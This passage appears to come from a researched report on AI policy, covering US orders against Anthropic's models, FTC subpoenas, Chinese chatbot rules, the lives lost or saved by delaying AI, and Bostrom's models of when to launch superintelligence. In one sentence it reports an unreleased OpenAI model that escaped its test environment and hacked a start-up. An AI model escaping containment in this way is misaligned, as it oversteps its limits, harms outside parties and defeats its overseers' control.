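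The courts had little time to decide who was right. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives demanded the legal justification on 18 June, according to a planning guide for businesses from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and the company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether.

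According to Alexander, officials relented only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the new and the earlier safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, the shutdown may have achieved very little. But the government has published no evidence that would let anyone check Anthropic's claim.

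Speed alone doesn't make the order an abuse. If officials have good reason to think that a new model helps people attack hospitals or power grids, they shouldn't have to wait for a trial before acting. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected instead that the letter set no standard. The letter didn't specify what Anthropic had to prove or how long the ban would last. Dario Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but based on independent assessments and with protection against political favouritism. The order against his company included no such protection.

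The order also changed what companies do without being ordered to. Alexander describes an informal system in which developers "voluntarily" hold back a model until they have satisfied the government about its safeguards against hacking. This is close to the licensing that libertarians fear, but no statute limits it, and the government issues no refusal that a developer could appeal.

### The Federal Trade Commission investigates

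The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

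The commission is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. This power fits AI better than export law does, since advertising a product as safe while hiding an accident is ordinary consumer deception. A company can also refuse a demand and make the commission justify it to a judge. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force changes to its models. The commission has also targeted OpenAI, which suggests a broader purpose than putting more pressure on a company that was already fighting the administration in court. The commission has announced no findings yet.

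### China's rules for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Any service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithms with the authorities. The official reasons are national security and the public interest. The rules also cover privacy, discrimination and copyright, which concern European regulators too.

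A Chinese technical standard from 2024 required AI providers to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They also needed a separate set of questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. As a result, DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, won't discuss the 1989 massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square. Chinese courts offer no independent check because they answer to the same party that sets the ideology.

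These measures are very different from the EU's AI Act and American licensing proposals, though The Daily Economy groups them together as government interventions that make innovators nervous. The Chinese government censored newspapers, search engines and social media long before it censored chatbots. Its AI rules extended that system, so they are poor evidence that safety rules lead a free country to censorship. But they do show that once a government decides which models may launch, it can use the same approval process to add political tests to the technical ones.

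### OpenAI reads the chats

Companies monitor people too. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to discuss when the company should report users.

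Alexander uses the case to argue that the surveillance people fear from AI 2040 already exists. He is right that employees read some conversations and consider reporting them. But he overstates this by suggesting that users get reported for saying "anything wrong", because in his own example the company read the posts and did not share them with the police.

The case raises a harder question about who should set the threshold for reporting users. Suppose a company has 500 million users and each year finds one account in 100,000 alarming enough for staff to review. Nearly all of those 5,000 people will never hurt anyone, but a company that has just failed to report a murderer will want to report many of them. If a minister presses the company to do so in a private meeting, the government gets reports on its users without passing a surveillance law. Constitutional limits on searches in the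 United States bind the government, but not a company that searches its own records on its own initiative. Therapists, by contrast, work under published rules about when they must warn someone of a dangerous patient.

### Bad officials or missing rules?

Apart from China's, all these official actions rested on laws that legislators had passed with something else in mind.

| What officials did | Law they used | What has limited it |
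|---|---|---|
| Made developers report large training runs | Defense Production Act, 1950 | A new president revoked it |
| Set conditions on chip sales to China | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Very little, since most lawsuits are barred |
| Blacklisted Anthropic | Two procurement laws, from about 2010 and 2018 | One court cancelled it and another upheld it |
| Barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
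| Subpoenaed AI companies | Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914 | Nothing yet, though a judge could |
| Required chatbots to follow official ideology | Interim Measures, 2023 | Nothing |

Patel would see much of this history as confirming his fears, especially the blacklisting, if Lin's findings survive the appeals. On this reading, the particular law hardly matters because an official with a grudge will find one to use, and Congress shouldn't pass more laws that could be used this way.

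Rozenshtein draws nearly the opposite lesson. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Just Security similarly suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders. The best evidence for this view is that Trump abolished a mild rule requiring a few companies to file reports but left a far more drastic power in place. Less than seventeen months later, his administration could still switch off two models worldwide with a letter.

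Improvised orders also make it hard for businesses to plan, a harm that libertarians care about. The Daily Economy's article borrows the term "regime uncertainty" from Robert Higgs, who argued that businesses stopped investing in the late 1930s because they couldn't predict what the government would do next. The article applies the term to AI legislation, but it fits the Fable order much better. A company can plan around a published reporting rule, but Anthropic's customers lost the model three days after its release because of a letter they weren't allowed to see.

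Missing rules are only part of the explanation, though. The older procurement law clearly required Hegseth to consult, put his findings in writing, rule out milder measures and inform Congress, and he didn't fully comply. The law didn't prevent the blacklisting, but it did give Lin grounds for cancelling it. A new AI statute would leave the old ones in place, so unless Congress made it the only route for blocking a model, an impatient official could still send an export letter.

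The two readings lead to different predictions. If officials are mainly the problem, they will treat friendly companies leniently and unfriendly ones harshly, whatever the law. One case for comparison is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked a start-up. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House responded with a bill to give the government an explicit shut-off power. If the executive branch treats incidents like that one as severely as it treated Fable's weaknesses, the suspicion of favouritism will fade. If missing rules are mainly the problem, one-off orders should become rarer in places that pass a clear AI law. Europe is the obvious place to check, but the European Commission has only had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August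 2026, so it is too early to tell.

Anthropic's two lawsuits are the closest thing so far to an experiment on whether a law's wording can restrain a government. The same officials took the same action against the company, and they lost under the law that mentions an adversary and won under the law that doesn't, which suggests that careful wording can help. But different judges heard the two cases, and the ones in Washington also stressed how much they should defer to the Pentagon on national security. If the full court rehears the case and agrees with Henderson about what the words mean, the argument for writing better statutes will be stronger. If higher courts uphold the blacklisting mostly out of deference, even a carefully drafted AI law might not protect a company when officials invoke national security.

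## What would a delay cost in lives and discoveries?

Accelerationists often start from the fact that about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this figure to argue that a world without superintelligence is dangerous too. He compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering surgery that might also be fatal. But surgeons ask for their patients' consent first, and Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone took such a risk.

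The daily figure includes deaths that would happen with or without a delay. About three million people died during the eighteen days in June 2026 when nobody could use Fable, and nobody blames the ban for those deaths. The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on what share of deaths the delayed AI would have prevented and how long its treatments would have taken to reach patients.

### From deaths to the cost of a delay

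Suppose an AI system eventually leads to treatments that prevent 1 per cent of deaths, or about 620,000 a year. If delaying the system by a year also delays every treatment that depends on it by a year, about 620,000 more people die in total. For a short delay, the number of extra deaths is roughly *N* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the number of deaths a year, *p* is the share that the AI would eventually prevent, and *d* is the delay in years.

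Hardly any of these people would die during the delay itself, and a politician who voted for it would probably have retired before anyone could count the deaths. Suppose the first treatments reach patients ten years after the AI arrives, and take another ten years to reach everyone who needs them. The share of deaths prevented would then rise by a tenth of a percentage point each year through the second decade. A one-year delay would keep that share a tenth of a point lower throughout that decade, so about 62,000 more people would die each year.

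The number of lives lost to a delay depends almost entirely on the share of deaths that AI would prevent, which nobody knows. If the share is 0.01 per cent, a year's delay would lead to about 6,200 deaths. If it is 50 per cent, the figure is 31 million. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, just under 2 per cent of everyone who dies, so an AI that halved road deaths worldwide would prevent about 1 per cent of deaths. Tuberculosis kills about as many people, but doctors have been able to cure it with drugs since around 1950, so those patients need clinics and money more than they need discoveries.

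The formula also assumes that a year's delay in AI delays every treatment by a full year. If something else, such as a shortage of laboratories, is holding treatments up, a year without better AI might delay them by only a few months. Counting deaths also gives a child who gains seventy years the same weight as an old man who gains one, and leaves out illness that doesn't kill.

### The compressed century

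Marc Andreessen's manifesto called preventable deaths from slower AI a form of murder. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, it lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes another line, which says medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together. Andreessen doesn't say what share of deaths AI would prevent or when, so nobody can put his claim into the formula. A Fortune columnist (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, but also asked about the lives AI might end. Few people want to slow medical AI, but biologists use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a cap on training those models would slow some medical research whether or not anyone intended it to.

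Dario Amodei makes a much more careful version of the claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for days without help, and runs as millions of copies at once. He predicts that such AI would produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on each other, so a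 large number of brilliant researchers could work on them at the same time. Amodei guesses that discoveries would then come at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could come a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and experiments often have to be done in sequence.

He thinks AI could cut deaths from cancer by 95 per cent or more. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so if he is right, a one-year delay would eventually lead to about 9 million more deaths from cancer alone, although some of those people would soon have died of something else. He also expects AI to double the human lifespan.

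Other heads of AI companies make similar forecasts. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects several, including Demis Hassabis's prediction of a "golden era for scientific discovery", and describes its own researchers as "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the change.

Only part of Amodei's forecast can be tested so far. He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (early 2026) he still thought it might be one or two years away or considerably further. The five to ten years begin only when it arrives, so his medical predictions can't be tested yet. But he listed proving unsolved theorems among the abilities such AI would have, and AI now does that. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026), Hall reported that AI had solved several open problems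 in mathematics, while drug discovery and experimental biology had not sped up nearly as much.

### What patients have gained so far

Some of the best medical evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every X-ray in the group without AI. In the other group, the AI sent low-risk X-rays to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted anything suspicious.

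With AI, the radiologists caught 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. According to an earlier analysis of the same trial, cited in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), AI also cut their reading workload by 44 per cent.

The trial mainly measured how many cancers appeared in the two years after a clear screening. Doctors found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference of 12 per cent that could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by 20 per cent or more. They narrowly succeeded, since the results could not rule out a rise of up to 18 per cent. The number of lives saved is harder to estimate. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared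 in the next two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have appeared later, and some might never have harmed anyone. The trial also measured cancers and not deaths, which would take many more years to count.

The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the full results came out in January 2026. That is nearly five years for software that needed no new medicine or factory, so the ten-year lag in the example above seems reasonable for a drug.

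AI-designed drugs have made some progress too. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was short and each group had fewer than twenty people.

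A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal. With numbers this small, a few more results could change the picture, but so far AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will cure a disease. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped one of its leading drugs, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after longer-term results failed to confirm the early promise.

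AI can also find new uses for old drugs. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that found a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The candidate, ripasudil, was already used in Japan to treat glaucoma. Robin did the reading and analysis within hours, when a team would normally need weeks or months. Researchers still have to give the drug to patients with macular degeneration and wait to see whether it preserves their sight.

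### More ideas than anyone can test

A survey of 637 American and British scientists suggests that many of them are also waiting for tests. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found that AI saved these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But about 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41 per cent had a bigger backlog of untested ideas than before, while 25 per cent had a smaller one. Hall notes that the researchers recruited people through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented.

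AI's work also takes time to check. Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Checking is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof line by line. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects theoretical subjects to speed up first for this reason. A biologist, by contrast, has to make a predicted protein and test it in something alive to find out whether it works. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

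Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions and a survey of scientists to estimate how much physical work limits AI's gains in research. According to Radar Digital (2026), the company's economists estimated that if AI did everything except the physical work, computer science, mathematics and statistics could produce 15 or 16 times as much for the same money. Biology, chemistry and materials science could produce only three or four times as much, because researchers there spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical tasks. With today's AI, the estimated gain is about 2 times in statistics and 1.4 times in chemistry. These figures are calculations of what could happen, and nobody has observed such gains.

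A three- or fourfold speed-up is far less than the tenfold one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted for biology. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the model leaves out the quality of ideas and Amodei's argument is mostly about quality. He expects AI to invent techniques as useful as CRISPR. Better ideas could also relieve the shortage of tests. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so an AI that could predict which ones would fail would free a great deal of laboratory and trial capacity. The second-phase results so far show little sign of this, but older AI systems helped design those drugs.

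AI might also speed up the tests themselves. Many trials struggle to recruit, and the *Agentic Economies* paper suggests using AI to search health records for suitable patients. Robots can already run some chemistry experiments, although James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers a case in which AI beats people at nearly every scientific task done on a computer, and concludes that physical evidence, validation and trust would then become the main limits. Still, 98 per cent of the academics who answered an OpenAI survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*).

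Faster design would have done little to speed up Covid vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and people outside trials began to receive it that December. A perfect AI could have saved only those two days. Amodei himself argues that regulators took nine months to approve vaccines that they arguably should have approved in about two. If he is right, changing how regulators handle trials in an emergency would have saved far more lives than a better design tool, and people could have supported that change whatever they thought about superintelligence.

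### Slowing new models or slowing old ones

The Swedish hospitals used a specialised program trained on about 200,000 examinations, and they started using it before ChatGPT existed. If a government stopped all frontier training tomorrow, they would still have it. Driverless cars, which cover the first of Andreessen's examples, are similar. A 2025 study by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but even a much smaller effect would save many lives if it held everywhere. The main obstacles to wider use are the price of the cars, local permits and public trust.

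Most of the benefits measured in patients or on roads therefore come from existing AI, and a rule about using AI in hospitals or cars could delay them much more than a rule about frontier training. The recent discoveries in mathematics, however, depended on the most advanced models and would have come later under a pause. So the strongest evidence that frontier AI speeds up discovery comes from a field where a year's delay causes almost no deaths. This could change quickly if the same models begin to speed up discovery in biology as they have in mathematics, and people who expect that have good reason to already measure the harm of a frontier pause in lives.

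Proposals for slowing AI would also delay different things. A register of data centres would delay almost nothing. The AI 2040 plan would let companies keep training models until they are about as capable as the best human experts, so patients would mainly miss discoveries that only a superintelligence could have made in the 2030s. The treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would delay much more, because it would stop nearly all progress in general-purpose AI and has no end date. It might also stop some purely medical models. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations to train, so biologists would need an exemption to build a successor.

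Libertarians worry about rules on using AI as well as rules on training it. According to Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the Cato Institute, a rule's short-run losses are the money spent on compliance and whatever people would have produced instead, while its long-run losses are the products that nobody develops because of it. Levine considers slower adoption of AI across the economy the greatest threat. He particularly dislikes rules that would require new approval each time somebody alters a model or uses it for a new task. Under such a rule, a hospital that adjusted a screening program to suit its own scanners might have to apply again.

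Levine's own survey of the law suggests the damage so far is small. More than 600 AI bills appeared in 2024, but fewer than 100 became law. He sorts these laws into studies, rules on AI-generated content such as fake pornography, and regulation of the models themselves. Only the third kind seems likely to delay a medicine. Colorado and Utah were the first states to pass such laws. He likes Utah's because it lets companies apply for relief from other rules while they experiment.

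Levine's evidence that strict rules do serious harm comes mostly from Europe. He notes that the seven largest American technology companies are worth twenty times as much as the seven largest European ones, and blames European regulation. But the gap was already huge before the European Union's main data protection law took effect in 2018, and Europe also has less venture capital and many separate national markets. Levine cites forecasts that AI could add 2 to 10 per cent to the world economy within a few years. In a world economy of roughly $110 trillion, delaying all of that by a year would cost between $2 trillion and $11 trillion, though no state law could delay more than a small fraction of it. He warns that hasty rules "may obstruct a life-saving therapeutic" but doesn't estimate how many lives would be lost.

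### Lessons from drug approval

Economists have tried to make that kind of estimate for medicines. In 1962 the U.S. Congress began to require drug companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs after 1962 with the number expected from earlier market trends. He concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, from about 40 a year to about 16. He found little evidence that the missing drugs were mostly useless. He estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their spending on medicines.

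Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell even in countries that hadn't changed their laws. Peltzman's count also gave a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Still, his study made economists take seriously the patients who die before a good drug arrives. Officials rarely hear about them because they usually never know the drug was coming, whereas a patient who takes a bad drug can complain to a newspaper. Regulators therefore get most of their blame for approving too many drugs.

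Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that delays at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, and that being stricter than foreign regulators saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. The range for deaths is wide because the estimate depends heavily on which drugs an author counts. In the 1970s, critics of the FDA often mentioned practolol, a drug available in Britain that, by one estimate, might have saved 10,000 Americans a year after heart attacks. Its maker then withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few.

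Tomas Philipson and colleagues found a better test in 2008. A 1992 law had let drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. They estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner. Even if they blamed the faster reviews for all the harm from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn, the loss was at most 56,000 years. This is good evidence that people die when a regulator is understaffed. But the new reviewers applied the same standards as the old ones, so the study supports giving regulators more staff and doesn't show that patients would gain from having no regulator. A government that wanted to license AI models could likewise hire enough people to do it quickly.

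The most famous success of drug regulation is the FDA's handling of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women around 1960. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Most of them were born outside the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company for more evidence of safety until the harm became known. She was using a power that the agency had held since 1938. The case therefore supports safety testing but is little evidence for or against the requirement that Peltzman studied, although public anger over thalidomide got that requirement through Congress. The FDA has also approved drugs that proved harmful, such as the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. One of the agency's own scientists estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease by the time its maker withdrew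 it five years later.

Accelerationists can fairly conclude from this history that caution has victims and that officials tend to overlook them, but the numbers don't apply to frontier AI. When a regulator holds back a drug, trials can measure roughly how many people it would save. A rule on frontier AI holds back a tool that might help somebody find a treatment, which would then have to go through the same trials. The harms also differ in scale. Even Vioxx hurt only people who took it, and its maker could withdraw it, but nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped human control. The record of drug approval greatly understates the value of caution for anyone who thinks that outcome is at all likely, though it may be a reasonable guide for someone worried only about bad advice from chatbots.

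Drug trials make patients wait, but doctors learn more about whether the drug is safe with each month of testing. A pause in AI development would bring a similar benefit only if researchers used the time to make AI safer, so how long a pause is justified depends on how quickly they could do that.

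## How long a delay do the formal models recommend?

If delaying superintelligence makes it safer but people keep dying in the meantime, there should be a best time to launch it. Philosophers and economists have built models to find that time, and their answers range from launching immediately to waiting for generations. The models differ mainly in whose lives they count and how quickly they assume safety research would reduce the risk.

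### Ten million years for one percentage point

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and began with what looks like an argument for hurrying. He estimated that a civilisation spread across the nearby galaxies could support 10²³ people. Each second of delay in settling them would then prevent about 100 trillion possible lives, more than a million times the number of people who now die in a year.

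Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts late loses only a small fraction of its future, whereas extinction would take all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years shortens it by 1 per cent, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk shortens its expected length by the same amount. He therefore thought that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

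In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, he made the stronger claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström cares about future generations too, but wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this kind of claim literally. His unease is understandable, because almost any policy, including the surveillance that libertarians fear, would pass such a test if it made extinction very slightly less likely.

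The 2003 argument also doesn't establish when to stop waiting. It supports delay for as long as delay lowers the total risk of extinction, and a long enough delay leaves time for other disasters.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's February 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view instead. It first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

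If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy after choosing to launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The bargain looks strange near that limit, because at a risk of 97 per cent people would accept almost certain death to raise their life expectancy from 40 years to 42.

The limit depends on how much life superintelligence would add. Bostrom calculates that if it added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent. He also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be under 54 years and the limit about 25 per cent.

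### The best date to launch

A second model lets the launch wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of death, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. With 40 years of life left, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The chance that a launch would kill everyone starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*). Someone's life expectancy, if the launch happens after *t* years, is then:

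E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that would follow.

Waiting longer makes sense while E(t) is still rising. Setting its derivative to zero shows that it stops rising once the launch risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The best waiting time is however long the risk takes to shrink from *p*₀ to that level:

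t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative answer means launching now.

Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 20 per cent a year. Then *r* is −ln 0.8, or about 0.223, and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 9.8 per cent. At that point, further research is cutting the risk by about 2.2 percentage points a year, while about 2.2 per cent of people die each year and so lose their chance of a very long life. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best choice is to launch immediately. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is about 3.2 years, and if it starts at 50 per cent, about 7.3 years. After either wait, the launch would still have nearly a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

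The table gives the best wait for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
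| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, an error that a reader spotted. The optimal wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Nobody knows which row describes the real world. A pause with no safety research would belong in the top row, where the optimal wait is always zero.

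Bostrom's death rate is also too high for judging short delays. In his model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, or about 200 million. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Both rates are consistent with people having 40 years left on average, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now. Because his model uses a constant rate, many of those deaths happen in the next few years instead.

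With the corrected death rate of 0.76 per cent and risk falling by 20 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk reaches about 3 per cent. That means waiting 2.3 years if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 8.5 years if it starts at 20 per cent and 12.7 years if it starts at 50 per cent. The AI 2040 plan's ten-year delay is best at a starting risk of about 28 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent under Bostrom's death rate. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could favour a ten-year delay without being especially pessimistic about AI.

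### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years, which economists represent with a discount rate. Bostrom uses 3 per cent a year as a medium value. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching beats never launching is 97 per cent if future years count as much as present ones, but about 44 per cent at this discount rate.

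Discounting has a much smaller effect on the best launch date when research is fast. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 20 per cent a year, discounting adds only about six months to the wait. It can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, since impatient people want the better life sooner. If life would be twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 per cent but falls by only 10 per cent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent cuts the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

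Bostrom also accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. He notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so he makes each extra year of life worth slightly less than the one before, using a figure from health economics. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with a 3 per cent discount rate and a doubled quality of life, this caution lengthens the recommended wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

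The preferences Bostrom assumes are probably not cautious enough. Ignoring discounting, someone with those preferences would give up a certain 40 more years of life for a coin flip between 102 more years and immediate death. Some people might accept that gamble, but most probably would not. Health economists also have no data on people choosing between 40 years and 1,400.

Bostrom concludes that a government that gave extra weight to the interests of the worst off should launch earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for a safer attempt. He rejects the view that people who have reached about 70 have already had a full life, which would favour a longer wait by giving more weight to the young. One of his reasons is a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than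 two-thirds would have given up at most one month of their last year in exchange for excellent health.

The argument is convincing for the old, who would die during a delay, but weaker for the poor. The poorest people still die of curable diseases such as tuberculosis, so they might wait a long time for rejuvenation, even though they would share the risk of extinction from the first day.

### A short pause near the end

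In the models so far, a year of safety research is worth the same whenever it happens. Bostrom doubts this, because researchers today have to guess how a superintelligence will work. Once they had a system nearly ready to launch, they could test it directly and use its abilities to help make it safe. He therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25 per cent a year for one year. Together these roughly halve the risk. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent a year after that. If such a system already existed with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the rate for the five-year period were 5 per cent, the best policy would be to wait 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about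 26 per cent.

Bostrom even finds that speeding up the earlier stages can be best, because it brings the useful pause sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But much of this advice follows directly from his assumptions. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumes progress slows at those points. A five-year burst of progress would have produced longer pauses.

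There are still good reasons to prefer a late pause. Safety tests on a finished system are more informative than tests on much earlier systems, and Bostrom shows that a decision-maker who can respond to tests does better than one who fixes a date in advance. A late pause also lets patients benefit from earlier AI in the meantime. The AI 2040 plan would also pause late, but for longer than most of Bostrom's pauses, and it would slow the earlier stages too.

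Better medicine would justify a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it. If people's death rate fell to that of healthy young adults before the launch, the best pause in the example above would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, it would grow from 6.3 years to 18. One reader on LessWrong complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. If Dario Amodei is right that powerful AI could double the human lifespan, the best policy might be to use that AI for medicine first and take much longer to develop superintelligence.

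### When only extinction counts

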